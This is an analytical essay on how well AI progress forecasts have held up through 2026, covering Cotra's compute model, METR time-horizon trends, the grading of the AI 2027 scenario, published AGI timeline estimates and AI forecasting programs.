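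The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review by people in the industry, is a better sample of one-year claims because it makes about ten forecasts each year and grades all of them. It counts 33 of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Only two of the ten made in 2025 were full hits, and five were partly right. The report grades its own forecasts and gives no probabilities, so its calibration is unknown. It attributes most of its misses to timing. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, which happened only after the deadline. Its forecasts were most accurate on products and adoption and least accurate on investment and geopolitics, though it made only four in each of the last two fields.

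### Todd's comparison of the groups

In October 2026, Todd compared these groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months. Todd found that superforecasters and the public were the most cautious, AI experts did somewhat better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. That fits Hassabis's forecast about Navier–Stokes and perhaps Amodei's about code, but not the older claims about radiologists and robotaxis, where the delay has been at least five years.

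Todd sat on the panel, is one of the forecasters being compared, and chose the questions. The main questions cover benchmarks, revenue and mathematics, where progress has been fastest. Todd mentions that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, but gives this little weight in the ranking. Including forecasts about the programmer trial, public concern and driverless cars would make the experts look less uniformly cautious. Many of the forecasts were for the end of 2026 or later, so the early-closing bias affects this comparison too.

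The comparison with company leaders is even looser, because panellists gave medians for precisely worded questions, while Todd had to decide which of the leaders' remarks in interviews and essays to count and what they meant. Leaders also know about unreleased models and have a commercial interest in sounding optimistic. Their good record over 18 months may mean that their knowledge has recently mattered more than their commercial interest, but they had the same interest when the robotaxi claims failed.

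Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within the stated ranges, and two were much too low. Todd had doubted that the faster trend would last and had misjudged how benchmark scores grow. Early on, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both double the score, so a forecaster who adds two points a year will fall far behind. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting better afterwards. Revenue is the only area where Todd may have overcorrected, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading laboratories at the end of 2026.

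AI revenue has grown faster than nearly everyone expected. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Even AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress, had the largest company earning less by now than Anthropic does, although its authors estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

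Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are a useful check because Cotra made them after finding that the previous year's benchmark forecasts had been too high. Cotra forecast a FrontierMath score of around 80% by the end of 2026, and AI had passed 90% by September. Cotra's median forecast for the combined December revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had nearly reached the median by August. Cotra also listed five things that AI probably still could not do by the end of the year, and expected four of those predictions to be right. One was writing, from scratch, a paper that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science would publish.

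## Extrapolating AI capability trends, 2020 to 2026

Cotra's best-known forecast, from 2020, extrapolated the growth of computing power decades ahead. Forecasters have since turned to trends in what AI systems can do, above all METR's time horizons, which now cover a long enough period to compare early extrapolations with results.

### Forecasting from computing power

Cotra wrote the 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. It reached a date in three steps.

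1. She estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", which she pictured as able to do almost everything remote human workers do. Nobody knew the figure, so she used biological comparisons, such as the computation in a human brain or in all animal brains over the course of evolution, and weighted them by plausibility.
2. She estimated the growth of "effective compute", the computation developers can afford multiplied by gains from more efficient algorithms.
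3. She worked out when the available amount would reach the required amount.

The result was a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which describes a 2025 review by John Crox. If transformative AI needed a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, that level would be reached around 2042 at the rate Cotra expected and around 2032 at the faster rate. When Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's updated version of the model, the median forecast for transformative AI moved from 2043 to about 2030.

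Cotra's estimates of spending and chip prices were close. Most of the error came from algorithms. She expected them to improve by about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She lowered that rate because progress on a narrow test might overstate progress towards transformative AI. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for a little under a third of the error on algorithms, and the choice of study for the rest. She had said she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

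The model also gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as 2030. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised it for using single values for uncertain growth rates. A range for algorithmic progress that included 200% would have made early dates much more likely. Transformative AI has not arrived, so the corrected date of 2030 matches current opinion but cannot yet be checked against an outcome. The blog's author also co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario.

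In 2022, Cotra moved her own median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040. She had revised the milestone more than the trend. The most important change she listed was that she now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because AI could then speed up its own development.

### METR's time horizons

Time horizons measure capability directly, mostly on software tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR fits a logistic curve for each system, which relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the time that skilled people need for a task. One way to write the curve is

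chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. These figures imply a β of about 0.8. The same curve gives 90% success only on tasks of about nine minutes, so a two-hour time horizon is far from reliability on two-hour tasks.

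The tasks are also self-contained. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to work a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, since someone who knows a project well would often be faster.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the 50% time horizon in March 2025, when the best model's was about an hour. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster in 2024. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest time horizon of a public model at 27 hours.

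Twenty months separate the two reports.

1. With a seven-month doubling, one hour becomes 2^(20/7), or about 7 hours.
2. With a 3.6-month doubling, it becomes 2^(20/3.6), or about 47 hours.
3. The reported 27 hours is 4.75 doublings, which implies one every 4.2 months.

The original trend was therefore too low by a factor of nearly four. Todd's March 2025 figures for the end of 2026, which assumed "a continuation of trend", also proved too low. Extrapolating the faster pace of 2024, a doubling every four months, would have given 32 hours.

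But METR measured the 1 hour and the 27 hours with different tasks. It added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones in January 2026, then added much longer tasks in the November update. If the new tasks gave every model half the time horizon that the old ones would have, the true growth since March 2025 was 54-fold, a doubling every 3.5 months. If they gave double, it was 13.5-fold, a doubling every 5.3 months. Time horizons 1.7 times shorter on the new tasks would be enough to reconcile 27 hours with a 3.6-month doubling. The period METR used to fit its trend could also explain part of the gap.

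The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts that failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would shift a forecast date by only about four months. A more serious but untested possibility is that METR's most skilled people attempted the longest tasks. Their times would then make those tasks look too short, and the error would change the slope of the trend.

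Equal proportional increases in task length may not be equal increases in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models had passed the easier range by early 2025, so some of the growth before then probably overstated their progress, which makes the fast growth since then more impressive.

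### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 3 April 2025) described how AI might develop up to superintelligence, with many dated figures. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year for the main events, but their median dates were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, so the team expected actual progress to be somewhat slower.

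The AI Futures Project graded the 2025 part of its AI 2027 scenario in early 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each measure, it estimated a pace of progress, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
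| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, against the published graph | pace of 1 | pace of 0.66 |
| 80% time horizon, against a corrected line | pace of 1 | pace of 1.04 |

The last two rows differ because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. The published line reached four hours at the end of 2025, but GPT-5 stood at 25 minutes that August. The authors took the corrected line from runs of their April 2025 model that reach expert-level coding in March 2027. They couldn't have fitted it to later data, but they selected it afterwards, so the published line is the fairer test of what they told readers.

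The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Counting each category of measure once gave 58–66%. Counting each of the 15 predictions separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The authors preferred the lower figures because they care more about what a given amount of computing power achieves.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the estimate had risen to 70–90% by August 2026. The rise may be partly because they dropped the old benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power.

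### Turning a pace into a date

The authors use the pace to move the scenario's dates with a simple formula.

new date = start + (scenario date − start) / pace

AI 2027, published in April 2025, placed the "Automated Coder" milestone at the beginning of 2027, 1.75 years later. An Automated Coder is an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. If progress runs at 75% of the scenario's pace, reaching the milestone takes 1.75/0.75, or 2.33 years, which gives mid-2027.

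| Pace | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 |
| 75% | Mid-2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 |

The method is easy to check, but it assumes that one factor stretches the whole scenario evenly. The graded part covers a period in which people still did most AI research. The later part depends on AI speeding up its own development, and a pace measured before that begins is weak evidence of how strong the effect will be. Growth in computing power and staff could also slow. The scenario placed a year or more of rapid progress in 2027. The first grading moved that period to late 2027 through mid-2029, and then to mid-2028 through mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

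Some of the measures are also poor guides to how fast AI is improving. The authors' largest error was on public awareness of AI. In comments under *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one of them accepted that this measure perhaps should not have counted, because AI does not improve faster when more people know about it. Leaving it out would have made the forecast dates earlier.

Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research, is the hardest measure to grade because outsiders can't observe it. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors called the figure an educated guess. They had also lowered their estimate in April 2025 but graded progress against the original, higher figure, which made progress since then look slower.

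Three months later, uplift had gone from one of the scenario's weakest measures to its strongest. In early November METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on an index of benchmark scores had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, though it had no decisive evidence of the cause (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred from this that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would be, five months ahead of the scenario (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

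In the scenario, research on AI software runs 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 1.7, which applies to all progress, including the part that comes from buying more chips. On Crox's figures, software accounts for a little under half of the growth in effective compute, so making only software research 1.9 times as fast would make total progress about 1.4 times as fast. A total of 1.7 would require software research to run about 2.5 times as fast.

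METR's estimate is uncertain enough to change this conclusion. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. The 1.7 figure seems to come from taking 80% of METR's estimate on a logarithmic scale, and doing the same to both ends of this range gives 1.2 to 2.4. At the lower end, the scenario would be ahead of reality. The estimate also covers one company and about a year.

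The authors' most aggressive model, from August, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November. They took the surprise as a reason to expect the next milestones sooner and moved their forecast dates much earlier. It would also have been reasonable to doubt the new measurement as well as the old model. The authors considered several reasons their model might have been wrong but reached no firm conclusions.

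### Start dates, curves and scales

A forecaster who extends a trend makes several choices that can move the result by years. The first is which data to use. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons grew about 3-fold a year before 2024 and 10-fold a year since, which is a doubling every 3.6 months. The post forecast a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November update shows no sign of it.

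Trend estimates can vary widely when they cover only a short period. The table uses METR's figures for the best models at various dates, including those for Claude Opus 4.5, from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), and Claude Opus 4.6, from *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

| Period | Change in 50% time horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March to August 2025 | 1 hour to 2 hours 17 minutes | 4.2 months |
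| March to November 2025 | 1 hour to 4 hours 50 minutes | 3.5 months |
| March 2025 to February 2026 | 1 hour to 12 hours | 3.1 months |
| February to November 2026 | 12 hours to 27 hours | 7.7 months |

The apparent return to the old pace in the last row probably isn't real, because the 12-hour figure was noisy and the tasks changed in between.

A forecaster must also decide whether the trend on a logarithmic scale stays straight, meaning steady doubling, or bends upwards. Suppose the Automated Coder needs an 80% time horizon of one working year (2,000 hours). The best figure in April 2026 was 1.5 hours, which is 10.4 doublings short. At four months per doubling, closing that gap would take about 41 months, until autumn 2029. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, it would take about 27 months, until summer 2028. With that speed-up,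 even infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months.

After five doublings, the two curves still differ by less than four months, about as much as a 2.3-fold error in the level, so the record so far is not enough to show which is right. The disagreement is over whether long tasks are fundamentally harder than short ones or mostly need the same skills applied for longer.

The choice of scale matters most for benchmarks, because scores can't exceed 100% and a rising line through the percentages will eventually pass that limit. The usual alternative is to fit the line to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score. On this scale, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 96% to 98%. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% in December 2024 to 40.7% a year later. Extending that trend in a straight line gives 70% for September 2026 using percentages and 91% using log-odds.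 The actual score was 94%.

Extrapolating benchmark scores in log-odds instead of percentages doesn't always give an accurate forecast. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55% in December 2024 to 72% in April 2025, when AI 2027 made its forecast. Extended another eight months, a straight line through the percentages passes 100% and one through the log-odds reaches 92%, but the record at the end of the year was 80.9%. Both lines were based on four months of unusually fast progress, which a change of scale can't correct. As with the cost trends of earlier decades, a small error in the slope produces a larger forecast error as the lead time grows.

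### From a trend to a milestone

Even a perfect forecast of time horizons would not give a date for the Automated Coder without an estimate of the time horizon it requires. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% time horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. By August the AI Futures Project was unsure whether any finite time horizon would be enough.

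That doubt led its forecasters to extrapolate uplift instead, since the milestone is easier to express that way. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, because a factor of 1 means no help, and assume that the remainder keeps doubling. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was speeding up coding by a factor of 2, that the remainder was doubling every five months, and that the speed-up at the milestone would be 20. The remainder must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the milestone would arrive in May 2028.

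The date depends heavily on two numbers that are hard to measure. The speed-up of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. The speed-up of 1.2 is the upper end of the range in METR's follow-up study of programmers, which METR thinks understated the benefit.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 |
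| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 |

The forecasters added revenue as a third measure and got similar dates from all three methods, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. The same people chose the inputs for all three, however, which weakens the agreement as evidence. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged they might have been biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting his figures.

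A reader of the August update questioned whether a large speed-up shows that a company could do without its engineers. Suppose AI does 95% of coding work instantly and people must do the other 5%. The work goes 20 times as fast, which meets Kokotajlo's threshold, but it stops if the people leave. In their fuller model, the forecasters do try to account for the last tasks that AI can't do. The main unknown is how long those tasks will take to automate, and the trend so far contains little information about that.

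Some evidence already suggests that benchmark trends overstate AI's performance in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the time horizons at 80% success implied by models' benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. The implied time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work improved as fast as the benchmarks, a gap of that size would amount to a delay of about a year and a half. Naam found that the gap was growing, which would make the delay longer. Naam inferred these time horizons from other benchmark scores instead of using METR's measurements, which weakens the comparison.

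METR's November update found a similar limit on work that is hard to check. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models far more easily on problems with checkable answers than on choosing a research direction, so the measured trend may be steepest on the tasks where progress is easiest.

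People who agree about the trend can therefore disagree by decades about when a milestone will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Lifland and the founders of Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI. Their timelines differ mainly because they disagree about how much benchmarks reveal about how far AI is from human level, and more accurate forecasts of benchmark scores would not settle that disagreement.

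## AI timeline estimates at the end of 2026 and the records behind them

At the end of 2026, the main published dates for human-level AI run from 2027 to 2050. They differ partly because of disagreement about how fast AI will improve and partly because forecasters are predicting different events.

### What each forecast covers

The most recent estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members answered in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) for them as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panellists estimated the probability that more than half of them will agree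 before 2100 that such a system exists and, assuming that this happens, when.

The AI Futures Project forecasts when two milestones will arrive, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Lifland and colleagues say the first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

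Metaculus has one question about "weakly general" AI and another about general AI. To count as weakly general, a single system must do what a typical college graduate can easily do, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. It has to solve the mathematics part of a US college entrance exam from a picture, explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and explain how it works. The general AI question has four conditions, one of which involves robots, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

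Three researchers also gave estimates in the autumn of 2026. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

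| Forecaster | Milestone | Date of forecast | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | November 2026 | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI | October 2026 | Within two to three years |
| Metaculus users | Weakly general AI | Mid-2026 | Median of September 2027 |
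| Metaculus users | General AI | Mid-2026 | Median of November 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | November 2026 | Median of 2040 |
| AI researchers | HLMI | Late 2023 | 50% by 2047 |
| Panel's superforecasters | AGI, by the panel's vote | April–May 2026 | Median of 2047, if before 2100 |
| Panel's experts | AGI, by the panel's vote | April–May 2026 | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

The survey of AI researchers has run once more since 2023, in December 2024, so even its newest answers are two years old.

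The panel's 2050 estimate assumes that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, the chance of this happening is 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each figure by 0.8 gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the typical expert's even-odds date for AGI is around 2057 rather than 2050. This is approximate, because the medians may come from different people.

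### How much of the spread comes from definitions

Definitions don't explain the whole spread, because the most demanding milestones don't have the latest dates. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat the top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance of an easier milestone, beating a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of tasks, by 2039. The panel's question also requires a commercial release, a limit on cost and a majority vote, which might delay its date by several years, but hardly by the decades that separate the two groups.

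The 2022 forecasts are a cleaner comparison because two groups answered nearly the same question at about the same time. Metaculus users had a median of 2040 for the harder set of criteria and the tournament's superforecasters had 2060, a 20-year gap that comes from who was forecasting.

Definitions matter more in Erdil's case. His median of 2040 is for full automation, which presumably includes physical work. The AI Futures Project's 2027 is for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which need not do physical work, so the two dates aren't directly comparable. In the same debate, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The AI Futures Project's nearest figure is 35–65% before 2028, about two to three times his probability with a deadline a year earlier. That is a large disagreement,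 but a year's evidence could move someone from one view to the other.

Forecasts from the same group change with the definition of the milestone. Metaculus users put general AI about three years after weakly general AI. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put full automation of labour 69 years after machines that can do every task. They were just as inconsistent about their own job. The median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's work by 2043, according to 80,000 Hours, but the survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047. Wording affects these researchers' answers so strongly that the survey is a poor guide to any particular date.

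80,000 Hours argues that Metaculus's general AI question is both too strict and too loose. An AI that does most office work might fail because the test includes robotics, which lags behind other abilities. But the test doesn't cover long projects or new scientific ideas, so an AI could also pass without being able to do most remote jobs. Metaculus's weak version of the question requires a system to explore all the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, a game that laboratories had largely stopped competing on by 2023. A capable system won't resolve the question until someone shows that it can do this.

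### Forecasters who update often

Metaculus users' forecast dates for AI have moved by decades. In early 2020 their date for weakly general AI was 2050. It was October 2042 by 2022 and January 2026 by 2023, according to The Decoder. January 2026 passed without the question resolving, and by mid-2026 the median was September 2027. The date for general AI was about 50 years away in 2020 and around 2031 by early 2025. It was April 2033 in a copy of the question that Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026, and November 2030 by that summer.

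The missed date of January 2026 is weak evidence against the 2023 forecast, since a median date should pass without the event half the time. The long shift in one direction from 2020 to 2025 is more informative. Forecasters who use evidence well can't predict the direction of their next revision, because today's forecast should already include any change they can foresee. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that people reacted too little to each piece of news, although a single large surprise, such as the success of language models, can produce a similar run. Since early 2025 the date has moved both ways, which is closer to what good updating would produce.

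Frequent revision makes the current forecast more useful but the track record harder to judge. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, mainly because of one METR estimate, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues all thought it likely in 2027. That is close to the date in their 2025 scenario, which they had moved later before this revision. If the milestone arrives in 2027, they could cite their first and last forecasts as accurate, while a critic could cite the later dates they gave in between. A fair score would count every version, weighted by how long it stood. All the forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so they could not be scored if there were a long pause in AI development, which the project's members are calling for.

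The expert panel updates much less. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer. These changes were small given that AI had overtaken several of the panel's forecasts in that period, but the scale is coarse, and forecasters who already expected AI to be as important as electricity had little room to raise their ratings.

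### A question settled by the panel's own vote

No existing test could show that an AI outperforms professionals in every non-physical occupation, so the Forecasting Research Institute let a majority vote of the panel decide. A vote avoids the disputes over resolution rules that trouble many prediction markets, and a benchmark that measures the wrong thing can't settle the question.

The drawback is that panellists are now forecasting one another's opinions as well as AI. If a system meets the written definition in 2030 and another tenth of the panel is convinced each year after that, a majority will agree only in 2036. A panellist who expects this should therefore answer 2036, which a reader would mistake for scepticism about AI. Panellists might also be reluctant to vote for a result that proves their own forecast wrong.

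The panel would have to exist until the vote. If members who stop believing in the exercise leave, or the organisers recruit new ones, the majority could change without any change in AI. The 2022 tournament had a similar question that depended on a single judge, Nick Bostrom. This avoids a changing panel but makes the outcome depend on one person's views and lifespan.

### Whether one-year accuracy carries over

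Nobody has a scored record of forecasting when AGI will arrive, so the case for trusting any date rests on success with other questions. Most of those questions asked for a benchmark score a year or two ahead, whereas forecasting AGI also requires estimating how scores turn into useful work. Evidence is lacking that forecasters who are more accurate on the short-range questions are also better at long-range ones. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on resolved questions had almost no correlation with their long-run views.

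The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists many failed forecasts of human-level AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec was confident that there would be humanlike computers by around 2010. The site lists only forecasts that have failed or are still open, but no AGI forecast could yet have succeeded. Because AGI has not arrived, every forecast that has come due was too early, and nobody can identify the forecasts that are too late until it does arrive. The list is good evidence that expertise in AI doesn't prevent wild optimism, but almost no evidence about whether 2050 is too late.

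Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 prediction about chess is a better comparison because the milestone was eventually reached. They predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took 39.

#### Reasons to think the dates are too late

Recent errors in forecasting AI capabilities have mostly been underestimates, some of them made by the forecasters who give the late dates. The panel's survey answers on METR's time horizons are an example. The record was 1.5 hours when panellists forecast the year an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

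1. Getting from 1.5 hours to 8 takes about 2.4 doublings.
2. At the pace METR had measured since 2019, one doubling every seven months, this would take 17 months, until September 2027.
3. For the experts' date of 2030 to be right, each doubling would have to take 18 to 23 months.

The experts were in effect predicting that progress would slow to less than half its long-run pace, just after it had sped up. Someone who expects such a slowdown will put AGI decades away, so if progress doesn't slow that much, the 2050 date loses much of its support.

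It is much less clear how far to correct the 2050 forecast for AGI. AI passed the median expert's FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2030 in about a fifth of the expected time. If the forecast wait for AGI were too long by the same factor, 2050 would become 2031. But FrontierMath, a mathematics test, was one of the panel's worst misses. The panel's forecast for AI-assisted work hours was only somewhat low, and no one knows which kind of question AGI resembles more.

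#### Reasons to think the dates are too early

Most forecasters rightly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth or employment by now, while public predictions that it would soon replace radiologists or write 90% of code failed. In a small test reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), staff at the research group Epoch AI gave six AI models 11 realistic tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. They concluded that AI could not yet automate their jobs. The models were among the best at the time, and the tasks were the kind of white-collar work that most AGI definitions cover.

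Naam found a gap between benchmark scores and real work inside OpenAI and Google, and the gap between the original AI 2027 scenario and that work is even wider. The task length the scenario implied for late 2026, at 80% success, was more than 110 times what the two companies reported, though part of the difference probably comes from the error in the scenario's published graph.

Flat employment and growth figures are weak evidence against a near date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, because only a few laboratories would be using it and the figures could stay flat for years after it exists. They are stronger evidence against a near date for full automation, which would have to show up in them. Spending on AI has not lagged behind forecasts. Todd notes that AI 2027 predicted its leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

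Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the forecasters with the best records on AI earned them on technical questions that trend lines could answer. In a 2021 essay about the years to 2026, Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that reason in notes to themselves and then become agents, and was about right on the size of the largest training run of 2024. The essay also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological networks, but neither happened on that scale. AI 2027 likewise predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but China's leading companies still compete.

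Nardo's examples are few and hand-picked, but they show a real weakness in near dates. A government could delay AGI by years by pausing training, and so could a crisis that cut off the supply of chips. Extending a trend line on a log-scale graph doesn't predict either event. The AI Futures Project assumes no deliberate slowdown, so its dates are forecasts of how the technology would develop without one, and a reader who wants a calendar date also has to forecast politics.

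### AI programs as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as strong human forecasters on short questions. Most of the best programs wrap a general model in software that searches for news, asks one or more models for a probability many times, and combines the answers. Many then adjust the result to correct for miscalibration. In a contest in late 2025, prize-winning entries made about 28 model calls per question and the others about seven, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's experiments.

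Metaculus runs these contests on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. It compares the combined forecast of the ten best programs with that of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the whole series. A negative score means the professionals did better, and zero means a draw.

| Season | Programs' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
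| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two gaps are small enough to be due to chance. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the programs' wins were often larger, according to Metaculus (2026). The programs did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions and better on numerical ones, though the samples were small. In the summer, four of the ten professionals individually beat every program.

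The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July 2026 on the institute's own test, which mixes questions generated from data series, such as share prices, with questions from prediction markets. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

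That claim is weaker than the Metaculus one, because the superforecasters answered only once, in 2024. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of later questions, but concedes that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated, whereas they normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. It also notes that forecasts from one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen, so it may have been copying them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are sound. They don't apply to the Metaculus contests, where the human forecasts were recent and the programs could not see them.

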